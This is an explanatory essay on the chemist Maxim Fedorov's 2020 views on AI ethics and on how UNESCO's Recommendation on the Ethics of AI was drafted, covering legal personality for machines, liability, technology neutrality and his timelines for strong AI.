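# Maxim Fedorov on AI ethics and the UNESCO Recommendation

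## Fedorov's career and the vocabulary of his argument

Maxim Valerievich Fedorov is a Russian computational chemist who also helped represent Russia in international talks on the ethics of artificial intelligence. In March 2020 he joined the group of 24 experts who wrote the first draft of UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, a nonbinding text that member states adopted in November 2021. In the talks, he argued that AI is a tool and that nobody should give it rights.

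The longest known statement of that position is Fedorov's interview with Tolstukhina, an editor at the Russian International Affairs Council, a foreign-policy think tank in Moscow. The Russian version came out on 30 June 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, and he may well have changed his mind since then about parts of what he said on the abilities of AI.

### Training and posts

Fedorov has a PhD in biophysics and a DSc (a higher doctorate that Russian scientists take later in their careers) in physical chemistry, according to the author note in *A Survey of Multi‐task Learning Methods in Chemoinformatics*, a 2018 paper he co-wrote. He did the PhD in Pushchino, a town of research institutes south of Moscow. In *As science develops, so does my scientific career*, a Skoltech profile from the pandemic years, he recalls that much of his thesis dealt with processing biomedical data, and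 that young scientists in Pushchino were already holding conferences on neural networks. Other methods worked better at the time, so he went into molecular modelling, which even then meant handling tens or hundreds of terabytes. When "big data" and "AI" became fashionable, he found he had been doing something close to them for years, and he calls the change mostly a "terminological rethinking".

He then worked abroad, leading a group at the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences in Leipzig. He later held a chair in physics at the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow, where he also directed ARCHIE-WeSt, a regional supercomputing centre. Skoltech gives 2011 as the start date for one of the two Glasgow posts.

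By October 2017 he was at Skoltech, the Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology, a private graduate university in Moscow that began in 2011 as a collaboration with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. By 2018 he was director of its Center for Computational and Data-Intensive Science and Engineering, a post he still held on 4 March 2020, when Skoltech (2020) announced that he was joining the UNESCO group. By that summer he was also vice-president for artificial intelligence and mathematical modelling. His biographies do not give the dates when he left Skoltech or started his next known post, as rector of Sirius University of Science and Technology on the Black Sea coast. He was rector by 1 December 2022, the date of a captioned photograph by Bogodvid (2022) that shows him at a session on AI in education.

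In the summer of 2023 Russia's science ministry made Fedorov acting director of the Kharkevich Institute for Information Transmission Problems, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences in Moscow. Some of the staff resented the appointment. T-invariant's *Acting deputy director of IPPI RAS became a scientist with a scandalous reputation*, a 2024 article mainly about one of his deputies, describes an open conflict in which many leading scientists lost their jobs or left. The physicist Andrey Rostovtsev, who wrote the article, worked at the institute and was involved in the conflict. The institute dismissed him in May 2025 for absenteeism, according to The New Times' *Founder of the free community «Dissernet» physicist Andrey Rostovtsev was fired* (2025); he replied that his job had never required him to come in. By then a Moscow court had ruled that the institute had unlawfully dismissed another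 prominent scientist, Mikhail Gelfand. The conflict is about how Fedorov ran the institute and has little to do with AI ethics, but it affects what former colleagues write about him.

Whether Fedorov still holds the post in December 2026 is unconfirmed. An undated conference biography, Startup Village's *Maksim Fedorov*, gives his title as acting director and his rank as corresponding member of the Academy, one step below full member. The latest dated evidence of him at the institute is *Интеллектуальный капитал в сфере искусственного интеллекта как драйвер технологического потенциала России* (Fedorov, Repin and Ignatyev, 2025), a paper on Russia's potential in AI. It gives the institute as the address of all three authors, which places him there in the second half of 2025.

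Fedorov was a chemist, not a philosopher or a lawyer. He was asked to help write global rules for AI partly because by 2020 he was running AI research at Skoltech, a prominent Russian university, and had just won an international prize from the computer maker Lenovo for AI work. His institutional ties probably mattered at least as much. Russia's national commission for UNESCO had set up a committee on AI ethics, chaired by Skoltech's president, Alexander Kuleshov, with Fedorov as executive secretary. Fedorov had also represented Russia at UNESCO's 2019 conference in Beijing on AI in education. Skoltech further lists work on technical standards, including a place in the working group on "trustworthiness" at the International Organization for Standardization, and expert roles at the Council of Europe and the OECD.

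### Predicting how much of a chemical builds up in fish

His chemistry matters to the argument because it is the AI he knows from the inside. A good example is Sosnin, Misin and colleagues (2018), in *3D matters! 3D-RISM and 3D convolutional neural network for accurate bioaccumulation prediction*, a project that Fedorov led. The team wanted to predict the bioconcentration factor of a chemical, which is a simple ratio:

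BCF = concentration in the organism ÷ concentration in the surrounding water

Researchers can measure the factor directly by putting the chemical in a fish tank, waiting until the levels settle, and then testing both the fish and the water (Skoltech, 2018). But this is slow and expensive, and regulators need the factor for many substances. A factor above 5,000 generally marks a compound as potentially dangerous.

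A theory of liquids can predict how water arranges itself around a molecule, but not how much of the substance ends up in a carp, because that depends on a long chain of biological processes. Machine learning can find a pattern without anyone writing down that chain. Researchers usually give a model a large, mixed set of facts about each molecule, which makes it hard to see what its predictions are based on. The team tried using only one kind of input, the arrangement of water around each molecule.

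The procedure starts with the structure of a molecule. Because most molecules can twist around their bonds, a program generates many possible shapes for each one, often 90 to 100. For every shape, a physical theory called 3D-RISM (the three-dimensional reference interaction site model) calculates the average density of water around it, inside a box 35 ångströms wide, an ångström being a ten-billionth of a metre. The theory works with the quantity

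h(r) = ρ(r)/ρ₀ − 1

where ρ(r) is the density of water's oxygen or hydrogen atoms at point r and ρ₀ is their density in ordinary water. Where the molecule makes no difference, h is zero. Where it pushes the water out entirely, h is −1, and where water crowds in, h is positive. The box holds 70 × 70 × 70 points, so each shape yields 343,000 values for oxygen and as many for hydrogen.

These two density maps go into a three-dimensional version of the type of neural network that recognises objects in photographs. Its four main layers detect patterns in the water at increasingly coarse scales, and a final layer uses them to predict the logarithm of the bioconcentration factor. The team trained the network on 537 molecules with measured values for carp and for fish of the salmon family, then tested it on 133 others, averaging the predictions over all the shapes of each molecule.

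The table gives the results for those 133 molecules. The error is the root mean square error in powers of ten, and R² is the share of the variation between molecules that the predictions account for. The two rows on electric fields come from an earlier version of the work, *Predicting bioaccumulation using molecular theory* (Sosnin, Misin and Fedorov, 2017).

| Method | Input | Error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
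| The team's network | Water densities | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| US Environmental Protection Agency's combined model | Many molecular properties | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| The team's network | Electric field and short-range forces | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| The team's network | Electric field only | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Boosted decision trees | Water densities | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| Linear formula | Two calculated quantities | 1.11 | 0.32 |

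An error of 0.66 on this scale is a factor of about four and a half, so a chemical whose true value is 5,000 could easily come out at 1,100 or 23,000. That is accurate enough for sorting a long list of substances but too coarse to settle a borderline case. Still, the network matched the American agency's model while using far less varied information, which was the purpose of the exercise.

It is less clear whether the water calculation was necessary. The 2017 version also reports a second check, in which the network was trained and tested five times on different splits of the data. The error was 0.65 with the water densities and practically the same, 0.66, with the electric field combined with short-range forces, which are much simpler to compute. Sosnin and colleagues nonetheless concluded that accurate results required the water calculation, and the 2018 paper leaves out the comparison.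 The case for the neural network is stronger, since the decision trees did clearly worse on the same water data.

### The chemical universe

In 2020 Fedorov had a much bigger use in mind for methods like this. Chemists, he told Tolstukhina, have researched about 100 million compounds, and perhaps tens of thousands of those in depth. The number of possible compounds is around 10^60. Somewhere in this "chemical universe" there could be cures for every known disease, or new materials for solar panels, and AI "can be our navigator" there. (He added that 10^60 exceeds the number of atoms in the Universe. It doesn't; the usual estimate for the observable part is about 10^80.)

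The metaphor is fair. By his figures, chemists have looked at one in 10^52 possible compounds. A computer checking a billion compounds a second would need about 10^33 times the present age of the universe to go through the rest, so someone has to choose which regions to search. Quick predictions of toxicity or effectiveness help with that choice because chemists can drop bad candidates before making them. Skoltech quotes him as saying that "prospective toxic drugs will not even be synthesized." In 2025, Fedorov and colleagues still named predicting the toxicity of little-studied compounds as a promising use of AI.

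However, Skoltech quotes Fedorov himself describing AI based on data as "a closed system" that analyses only what is already known and can accumulate errors. He was explaining why such a system should not grade new knowledge, but the same worry applies to a navigator in unexplored chemistry. A model that learned from 537 molecules may be badly wrong about one that resembles none of them. Adding physics partly addresses this, since the theory of liquids also holds for unfamiliar molecules. Sergey Sosnin, first author on the fish study, hoped the method would eventually cope with "exotic" compounds, but the 133 test molecules came from the same database as the training set, so they can't show whether it handles such compounds.

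### Four terms

A network that turns a map of water into one number is a clear example of **weak AI**, meaning a system built for a particular task. In 2020 Fedorov classed all existing AI as weak, describing it as a stack of technologies, code and hardware, with nothing mystical about it. That was a natural view for someone who had spent years on programs like the network above. It is less clear whether he would describe the general-purpose systems of 2026 the same way.

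**Strong AI** is AI with general, human-level abilities, though some writers also require it to have a mind. The philosopher John Searle, who introduced the phrase in 1980, used it for the claim that a computer running the right program would literally have a mind. A machine might do everything a person can do at work and still have no inner life, so it could meet the first definition without meeting the second. Fedorov did not define the term in the interview where he said strong AI was at least 50 years away, so his forecast could be about either sense.

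**Subjectivity** is the word most likely to mislead an English reader. It translates the Russian *субъектность* (subyektnost), the status of being a subject, someone who acts for themselves and can hold rights and duties. Russian has a different word, *субъективность* (subyektivnost), for bias or personal opinion. The English text of the interview adds to the confusion by also using "subjective" in this everyday sense, where Fedorov complains that foreign experts rely on opinion instead of research. When he says that technologies have "no subjectivity, no 'I'", he means that they are not subjects. He therefore considers the phrase "AI dictatorship" misleading, because a dictator has to be a subject.

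**Legal personality** is narrower. It is the capacity in law to hold rights, owe duties and be liable for damage. Adults and companies have it. The Russian term, *правосубъектность* (pravosubyektnost), is *субъектность* with the word for law in front, so it is easy to slide from one idea to the other, and Fedorov's remarks in 2020 move between them quickly. But a company can own property and lose a lawsuit without having an "I". Even if he is right that there is nobody inside the machine, a legislature could still make it a legal person, so an argument against doing so needs another basis, such as who would pay for the harm.

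## The UNESCO Recommendation and the dispute over rights for machines

In 2020 Fedorov said that some participants in the UNESCO talks had wanted to treat AI as a sort of member of society, and that his side had stopped them. Readers can check part of this account against UNESCO's successive drafts.

### Two years of drafting

The work began in November 2019 at UNESCO's General Conference, the meeting of all its member states. Fedorov and Kuleshov attended as technical experts in a Russian delegation under the science minister, Mikhail Kotyukov, according to Skoltech's *Maxim Fedorov Takes Part in a Debate on the Ethics of AI*. On 21 November Fedorov joined a debate on whether UNESCO should write rules on AI ethics. Forty-four states spoke, and support was unanimous. The conference asked UNESCO's Director-General, Audrey Azoulay, to prepare a recommendation.

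A UNESCO recommendation is weaker than a treaty. States don't ratify it. They agree on norms, and UNESCO invites them to apply them in their own law and report back, generally every four years, as UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020) explains. Fedorov still thought the wording mattered a great deal, because he expected the text to become a basis for regulatory standards. Later negotiators could cite even a single mention of the subjectivity of machines.

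In March 2020 Azoulay appointed 24 experts from all of UNESCO's regions. UNESCO called them independent and left the content and structure of the draft to them. That April Skoltech also used the word "independent", but added that Fedorov "represents the Russian professional community". He was executive secretary of the committee on AI at Russia's UNESCO commission. The committee had held its founding meeting at the Foreign Ministry, and Skoltech described it as a "mouthpiece" for Russian experts. Fedorov said the committee had helped define the main topics for his group. In the interview he also speaks for Russia as "we", saying "we were the only country" to call for a scientific approach, and describes his opponents as a group of states. He seems to have seen himself as Russia's voice in the group, even if nobody in Moscow gave him instructions.

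Because of the pandemic, the experts worked online. They held their main discussions from 20 to 24 April and completed UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020) by 15 May. UNESCO then consulted the public from June to August. The online questionnaire drew more than 800 responses, regional meetings brought in over 500 participants, and workshops about 500 more. Together these produced more than 50,000 comments, according to the cover page of UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The experts had only a few weeks to revise their text in response, and the new draft is dated 7 September.

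Governments then took over the draft. Forty-eight states and two observers sent written comments, which UNESCO's staff worked into the text in January and February 2021. According to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), a week of talks in April covered only a small part of the draft, so delegates held twelve more days of consultations and went through over 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs. They finished on 25 June, and the member states adopted the Recommendation that November.

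### Fedorov's account of the disputes

The interview came out about six weeks after the first version of the Recommendation and before the experts revised it. Fedorov discusses subjects from car factories to the Russian AI industry, but he is most specific about UNESCO because he had just attended the meetings he describes.

Fedorov told Tolstukhina that a group of states was promoting the subjectivity of AI and trying to introduce the idea of AI as a "quasi-member of society". He saw this as an attempt to give robots rights. He said most countries opposed it, and his side had managed to remove every such insertion from the group's agenda.

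He also described a disagreement over the group's use of the term human-AI "relationships", which he objected covers everything possible between two people. "We" proposed "interactions" instead, and some foreign colleagues resisted, but the group eventually resolved the disagreement. Fedorov wanted a very clear border between people and AI. He thought that without early prohibitions some countries would legalise marriage with sex dolls, and that people would then ask for church weddings. He blamed corporate money and "a different system of values and culture", citing Japan and its tradition of worshipping the spirits of mountains, trees and homes.

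The only known account of these arguments is Fedorov's own. The rapporteur's report records a contribution by the chair of the expert group's bureau in 2021, but that contribution was about the relation between ethics and law.

### What the drafts contain

The idea that Fedorov defended was already close to orthodoxy before the expert group first met. On 10 April UNESCO had given the experts a working document with a long annex of principles from earlier codes, and several of these matched his position. UNESCO's own advisory commission on the ethics of science had written in 2017 that no robot, however sophisticated, can be ethically responsible for anything, and had assigned that responsibility to the state and to the people who design, make, sell and use robots. UNI Global Union, an international trade union federation, wanted machines to "maintain the legal status of tools". A World Economic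 Forum text from 2020 said that people should never delegate responsibility to an AI.

The table follows five points through the drafts. Its last column comes from the 25 June version of UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

| Point | May 2020 | September 2020 | June 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal personality for AI | No | No | No |
| Who bears responsibility | A person or an "existing legal entity" | The same, with "should" hardened to "must" | The same, as a task for states, and covering remedies |
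| Contact between people and AI | "Interaction" | "Interactions", but also "diversity in relationships" | "Interactions" and plain "diversity" |
| Anthropomorphism | No paragraph | States should raise awareness of it | Also covers technologies that mimic emotions |
| What algorithms and AI systems do | "Behaviour" | "Behaviour" | Mostly "functioning" |

The text that UNESCO finally adopted keeps the June wording on legal personality, robots and anthropomorphism almost to the letter.

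By 15 May Fedorov had got what he wanted on legal personality, though perhaps not through his own efforts. The experts wrote in paragraph 94 of the first version that responsibility must always lie with a natural or legal person, "nor should a legal personality be given to an AI system". The later texts rephrase this without weakening it. The word "existing" in the principle on responsibility also prevents a state from meeting the principle by inventing a new kind of legal entity for robots.

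The phrase "quasi-member of society" appears in neither of the 2020 drafts. Its absence is consistent with Fedorov's account, but also with the idea never having come close to being included. The dispute he describes took place before the first draft was written, and none of the drafts shows who proposed a change.

The wording on interaction also matches his view. The May version uses "interaction" wherever people deal with AI systems. In September the experts added several paragraphs on robots and asked for guidelines on "human-robot interactions and their impact on human-human relationships". This matches his distinction between the relationships people have with each other and the interactions they have with machines. In the next paragraph, though, the experts wanted human-robot interactions to respect "the promotion of diversity in relationships", which a reader could take to include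 relationships with robots. By June 2021 the words "in relationships" were gone.

A less obvious change also favored Fedorov's position. The September draft warned against threats to harmonious coexistence between "humans, non-humans, and the natural environment". In June 2021 "non-humans" became "other living beings", which excludes robots. But one edit in September went against his position. The May version said that AI could in the long term challenge humans' special sense of experience and consciousness, "but this is not yet the case". The experts replaced "consciousness" with "agency" and deleted the reassurance.

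The paragraph on anthropomorphism would have pleased Fedorov, since it recommends that states look even at the language people use about AI. But it first appeared after the consultation, so any of the 50,000 comments may have prompted it. Under the September draft of the adjacent paragraph, users should be able to tell whether they are dealing with a living being or an imitation. By June, governments had strengthened it so that users should also be able to refuse the imitation and ask for a human.

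The best outside evidence for his story comes from the 2021 talks. According to UNESCO, there was a strong consensus to keep the provision against legal personality, but Japan, the country Fedorov had named a year earlier, commented that it was important "not to close the door" on the discussion. This was much milder than the call for rights he had described. Japan's delegates pointed out that there was no international consensus on the question and that it might matter in future. Japan had also paid for the final session of the talks and for the working document of April 2020, which contained the quotations about machines as tools. Russia recorded several objections, including ones about whistle-blowers and the term "gender diversity", but none about legal personality.

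Fedorov was right about the outcome and probably right that there had been some disagreement. How much he personally contributed is unknown.

### Who pays when a machine does harm

Fedorov gives two kinds of reason against rights for machines. The much stronger one is about money. He answered "Absolutely" when Tolstukhina asked whether the supporters of robot subjectivity might be trying to avoid responsibility.

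He argues that responsibility should stay with the people who create the machine. If the law made the computer itself responsible for its errors, the authorities would punish it by "pulling the plug or formatting the hard drive" when it caused damage. The maker would lose very little, having already taken the profit, and somebody else would be left with the damage.

Some invented numbers show why this is more than a complaint about fairness. Say a delivery robot earns its maker $1,000 a year and causes $1,500 of damage:

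- If the maker is liable, it loses $500 a year, so it has to make the robot safer or stop selling it.
- If the robot is liable and owns nothing, the victims can win in court but can't collect. The court may order the robot's destruction, and the maker buys a new one for, say, $300. It is still $700 ahead, while the public is $1,500 worse off.

In the second case, the maker has no financial reason to fix the robot, whether or not the robot is conscious. Lawyers call a defendant like this robot "judgment-proof".

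The argument also holds for a system that learns and acts by itself, even though its maker may not have caused the harm in any ordinary sense. In their working document, UNESCO's staff distinguished causal responsibility (what brought a result about) from liability (who bears the consequences). Neither implies the other, so a court can accept that the robot's own choice led to the accident and still hold the company liable.

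The Recommendation only partly delivers what Fedorov wanted, though. It keeps liability with "AI actors", which rules out blaming the machine, but since September 2020 the definition of these actors has included end-users as well as programmers and companies. The June 2021 text adds that liability should correspond to each actor's role. A maker could still try to shift liability for damage to its customers.

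### Technofascism and armed drones

His other reason is a prediction that rights for machines may lead to "a sort of technofascism", so inhuman that all earlier atrocities would pale beside it. First, people would come to think that they should educate AI instead of hurting it. (He insisted that he was not joking and that speakers at high-level conferences were already saying such things.) This would produce a "juvenile justice for AI". Russian conservatives use "juvenile justice" as a term of abuse for officials who interfere in families, which may be why he found the prospect so terrifying. Next, robots would defend the rights of robots, and a drone might burn down someone's apartment to protect another drone. A group of people who controlled the machines would be behind all this.

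He offered no evidence for this sequence, and most of its steps don't follow from the ones before. Legal personality consists of separate capacities, and legislators choose which ones to grant. A company can own a building and sue a tenant, but it can't vote or marry, and it has no right to use force to protect a subsidiary. A state could likewise let a robot hold a bank account without giving it any right to use force.

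Only the last step of the argument is worth keeping. If a machine acts for its owner, then rights for the machine are in practice extra rights for the owner, and someone with a million machines would have a million times as many. This would plainly be dangerous if the rights included free speech or a vote. The step also fits his view that machines have no "I" of their own, since somebody else would then always exercise their rights. But people who control armed drones are dangerous whether or not the drones have legal rights, though such rights would give them an excuse, perhaps a useful one.

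### Companies, rivers and machines that might suffer

The usual reply to Fedorov is that companies have had legal personality for centuries without being human. Limited liability creates the same asymmetry he complains about, since shareholders keep the dividends in good years and lose no more than their investment in a disaster. The law manages this with insurance, capital requirements and, in extreme cases, personal liability for the owners. The same measures could work for robots. If the robot in the example had to carry insurance, the premium would be about $1,500 a year, and the maker would again lose $500.

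The European Parliament raised a similar idea in February 2017, when it asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. The same resolution proposed compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The proposal is better known than any from Japan, and it grew out of lawmakers' concern about compensating victims rather than animist beliefs.

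Yet if insurance covers the damage, it is hard to see what the robot's personality adds, because the maker could buy the same policy. In *Of, for, and by the People* (2017), Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant accepted that a legislature could make a machine a legal person, but expected that people would use such persons to shield themselves from liability and that victims would struggle to hold the machines to account. In 2018 more than 150 European specialists signed an open letter against the Parliament's idea. Other specialists thus shared Fedorov's concern about liability, and his critics need to explain what electronic persons would do that an insured manufacturer couldn't.

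Another argument for legal personality does not concern liability. "A person is a person, and a tree is a tree," Fedorov said, "and they have different rights." Their rights do differ, but some trees and rivers have rights too. A footnote in the April 2020 working document mentions the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which a 2017 law recognised as a legal entity with rights, powers and obligations, both to protect the river and to settle Māori claims. The example shows that a legal person need not be human. But the river has no manufacturer or seller who could use its legal status to avoid liability, so the example does not show that a commercial product should be a legal person.

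Some philosophers would reject his starting point as well. Mark Coeckelbergh, and later David Gunkel in *Robot Rights* (2018), argued that a thing's moral standing comes from how people live with it and respond to it. On this view, moral standing doesn't require proof of an inner life, which nobody can give conclusively even for other people. If they are right, "there is no 'I' in there" doesn't settle whether a machine has moral standing. The weakness of this view is that a firm can design its companion robots to be lovable, and it would be odd if good product design could create a moral claim. The governments seem to have had a related worry in 2021, when they added a warning about AI that manipulates human cognitive biases.

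The most serious challenge comes from research on AI welfare, most of it later than the interview. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or robustly agentic in the near future, and that companies should start assessing their systems for signs of it. The paper doesn't claim that any existing system is conscious. But if one were, it could have interests of its own, and saying that "a tool has no rights" would assume, without argument, that it was only a tool. The group's reading already included wording that could cover a conscious AI system. The annex of April 2020 quotes the Montreal Declaration, a Canadian code from 2018, which says that AI should serve the well-being of "all sentient beings".

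Fedorov could accept much of this without giving up his argument about money. Many countries punish cruelty to dogs, but a dog can't own property, and its owner pays when it bites someone. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic let some of its models end abusive conversations, partly as a precaution for the models' own sake, and this didn't make the models liable for anything. Fedorov feared that protecting AI from harm would lead to letting its makers off, but lawmakers can avoid this by dealing with the two questions separately.

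## AI as a tool, strong AI and the harms he considers real

Fedorov opposed rights for machines as part of a broader view of what AI is and which of its dangers deserve attention. He set out this view in 2020, and some parts of it have held up much better than others.

### The position of 2020

The World Economic Forum in Davos had recently discussed the threat of a digital dictatorship of AI when Tolstukhina asked Fedorov how real it was. He replied that there is no evil in AI because it is only code and hardware with no "I". He called technologies "ethically neutral" and said people decide whether to use them for good or evil. In his view, journalists and others without a technical education have invented a being that doesn't exist, sometimes the Terminator and sometimes a benevolent super-being. He said strong AI will not appear for another 50 to 100 years, "if at all", and that while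 committees discuss it they miss threats that are already here.

Early in his argument, Fedorov moves from "there is nobody inside the machine" to "the machine is dangerous only if people use it badly". The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because something with no "I", such as an avalanche, can be dangerous without anyone misusing it.

### Is technology neutral?

A good example from chemistry, his own field, supports his view. Fabio Urbina and colleagues worked with software that searched for new medicines and penalised candidates for toxicity. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022) reports that when they rewarded toxicity instead, the program proposed 40,000 molecules in under six hours, including the nerve agent VX. The results differed because people had given the software a different goal, with hardly any change to the software itself.

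UNESCO's staff had started from the opposite premise, describing AI technologies as "not value-neutral" in the working document of April 2020. They gave no argument for this there, and the phrase appears in a sentence about why UNESCO was the right organisation for the job. The reasoning appears in the drafts, where the experts wrote of biases that AI systems can "embed and exacerbate". Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had run into this problem with an experimental program for rating job applicants. Although nobody at Amazon had decided to use it for evil, the program had learned from ten years of CVs, most of them from men, and it marked down CVs that contained the word "women's".

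Fedorov and UNESCO mean different things by "neutral". Amazon's program was neutral in Fedorov's sense because it had no intentions, but not in UNESCO's, because it favoured some people over others whatever the recruiter intended. Fedorov nearly conceded this when he said that the creator of an algorithm ultimately "dictates our rules and desires". If that is true, a finished product carries its maker's preferences to everyone who uses it.

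### The harms he named

To illustrate the dangers he had in mind, Fedorov described Japanese car plants with barely any people on the floor, where a driverless train brings in the parts and a finished car comes out. This exaggerates how automated the industry is. Robots do most of the welding and painting in car factories, but final assembly still needs a lot of people, and in 2018 Elon Musk admitted that "excessive automation" at Tesla had been a mistake.

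Fedorov was more concerned about people's purpose than their wages. In the past, he said, people could justify their existence by earning money, consuming or creating jobs for others, but now none of this is necessary. He wanted society to work out what people are for right away, "and not in ten years when it will be too late". But later in the same interview he says AI amounts to image recognition, navigation and better sensors. If so, it isn't obvious why people should become superfluous so soon.

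The UNESCO texts treat the problem as one of skills and income. In May 2020 UNESCO's experts proposed retraining, and safety nets for workers who can't retrain. Governments added stronger social protection and possibly new taxes in the adopted text, UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). None of this would help someone who has an income but no idea what to do with their life. The Recommendation comes closest to Fedorov's worry in a remark that AI could in the long term raise concerns about human "worth and dignity".

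Fedorov also worried about people who follow algorithms instead of their own judgement. Tolstukhina had quoted the historian Yuval Noah Harari on the millions who let Google or Netflix tell them what to read and watch. Fedorov agreed that human consciousness might become "robotized" and lose its creativity. He said that drivers follow their sat navs even when the route isn't the best one, and that people feel compelled to answer every message.

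Some evidence supports his example of the drivers. Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot tested 50 regular drivers for *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (2020). Those who had relied on GPS more were worse at finding their way without it. The researchers retested 13 of them three years later and found that heavier GPS use was associated with a steeper decline in spatial memory. Thirteen people are too few to settle the matter, but the result is consistent with what he expected.

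The Recommendation that governments adopted addresses this harm too. It asks states, companies and civil society to investigate how recommendations made by AI affect people's "decision-making autonomy", a request missing from the equivalent paragraph of UNESCO's September 2020 draft. It also says that AI in schools should support learning "without reducing cognitive abilities".

This harm doesn't fit his claim about neutrality very well. Any damage from a sat nav comes from ordinary use of a product that works. The driver who follows it isn't using it for evil, and the company that made it probably meant well.

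Fedorov opposes legal personality for AI because of the last harm on his list, that makers escape responsibility. Under the Recommendation, people may hand over control to an AI system in limited contexts, but the system "can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability".

### Threats that "do not exist"

Fedorov put much of the blame for exaggerated fears on journalists. Some newspapers did illustrate every article on AI with a picture of the Terminator, but by 2020 computer scientists were worried too. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a very capable machine could do great damage by pursuing a badly chosen objective, even if it had no self and hated nobody. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who developed modern neural networks, signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction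 from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

He also complains that talk of distant threats makes people miss the present ones, which is plausible, since attention is limited. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it, but no less worried about bias or disinformation. The experiments measured public opinion, so a committee with a fixed number of meetings might behave differently.

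The expert group is such a committee, and its drafts allow a rough check. In paragraph 40 of the first version, in May 2020, UNESCO's experts called for continuous support for research on the risks of different ways to build "long-term AI", a term they didn't define, "to avoid catastrophic harms". This was one sentence in a text of more than ninety paragraphs, most of them about subjects like bias, privacy and jobs, so it is unlikely to have distracted anyone much.

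By 7 September the experts had removed both phrases from the sentence, and paragraph 64 of the new UNESCO draft mentions only research on "potential safety and security risks of AI technologies". Governments kept this wording in 2021 and added that businesses should support the research too. The adopted text doesn't mention catastrophic harm, but it calls for measurable, testable levels of safety and for humans to make the final decision when it is hard to reverse or may involve life and death.

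The experts themselves dropped the reference to catastrophe during the revision that followed Fedorov's interview. The change fits his views, but there is no public record of who proposed it or why. The later wording is broader in one respect, because it covers all AI, but a civil servant reading it today could not tell from it that the experts once had catastrophes in mind.

Fedorov compared the fear of AI with the response to the coronavirus. He told Tolstukhina that the world was destroying its economy "under the pretext of fighting the coronavirus" and forgetting that a weaker economy also shortens lives. It is reasonable to count the harms of responding to a threat, but the link between the economy and life expectancy is less direct than he suggests. The economist Christopher Ruhm found in *Are Recessions Good for Your Health?* (2000) that American death rates tended to fall when unemployment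 rose, although people in richer countries do live longer over the long run.

The comparison undermines his argument about AI. He was criticising fear of threats that don't exist, but the virus had killed about half a million people by the day the interview came out. Before 2020, a pandemic was itself a danger that specialists warned about and most governments put off preparing for. The experts at UNESCO had asked for some research, and no one had proposed shutting down the economy because of strong AI.

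### Fifty years at least

The lower end of Fedorov's 2020 forecast of 50 to 100 years was close to the middle of expert opinion. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a 2016 survey that asked 352 machine-learning researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 50% chance within 45 years, but also a 10% chance within nine. Fedorov's mistake was to treat 50 years as the minimum. If something enormous has a 10% chance of happening within a decade, it makes sense to prepare for it now.

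He gave no method for his figure either, although in the same interview he wanted decisions on AI ethics to rest on "strict logic, models and experiments" and spoke of simulating millions of scenarios. When he was vice-president of Skoltech, it published a page that called the hype around AI "unwarranted" but also listed exponential growth and "difficulties in predicting the effects" among the technology's features. Those two features are reasons to be wary of ruling anything out for half a century.

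He also said that there had been no "qualitative breakthroughs" yet. OpenAI had published GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, a month earlier. Five months later, in a field close to his own, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments do. Fedorov thought that a leap would need "a different approach", but much of the progress since then has come from using the existing approach with far more data and computing power.

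Three results from 2026 show how far this has gone:

- **Unfamiliar problems.** ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test in which a player has to work out how an unfamiliar environment operates. At its launch humans could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation (March 2026) in "ARC-AGI-3". By November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb".
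- **New mathematics.** In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about which approximations computers can find efficiently. Scott Aaronson (October 2026), in "The Mathocalypse", relates that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof invents a completely new construction.
- **Paid work.** The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent managed 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025) introduced the test in "Remote Labor Index". Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, as Anthropic (November 2026) reported in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2".

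A system that falls short on more than half of freelance projects can't yet do everything people can. But for Fedorov's minimum to hold, progress would have to stall just before that point and not resume until 2070. His timeline was wrong if strong AI means general, human-level abilities. If it means a machine with a mind, these results are very little evidence either way, because they all measure what a system can do. His warning that people had less than ten years to think about their purpose has held up much better, although he was thinking of factories and the freelance projects are mostly desk work.

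The proof also bears on his view that AI based on data is a closed system, unfit to grade new knowledge. He cited Ptolemy and Copernicus, presumably because a program trained on Ptolemy's astronomy would have marked Copernicus wrong. OpenAI's model had learned from existing mathematics and still found something new, so the system was less closed than he thought. The proof doesn't settle whether such a system can grade new knowledge. It has a version for Lean, a program that checks each step by fixed logical rules, so nobody has to rely on a data-trained model to assess it. Chemistry has no equivalent of Lean, so his advice may still be sound there.

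### Dangerous without a self
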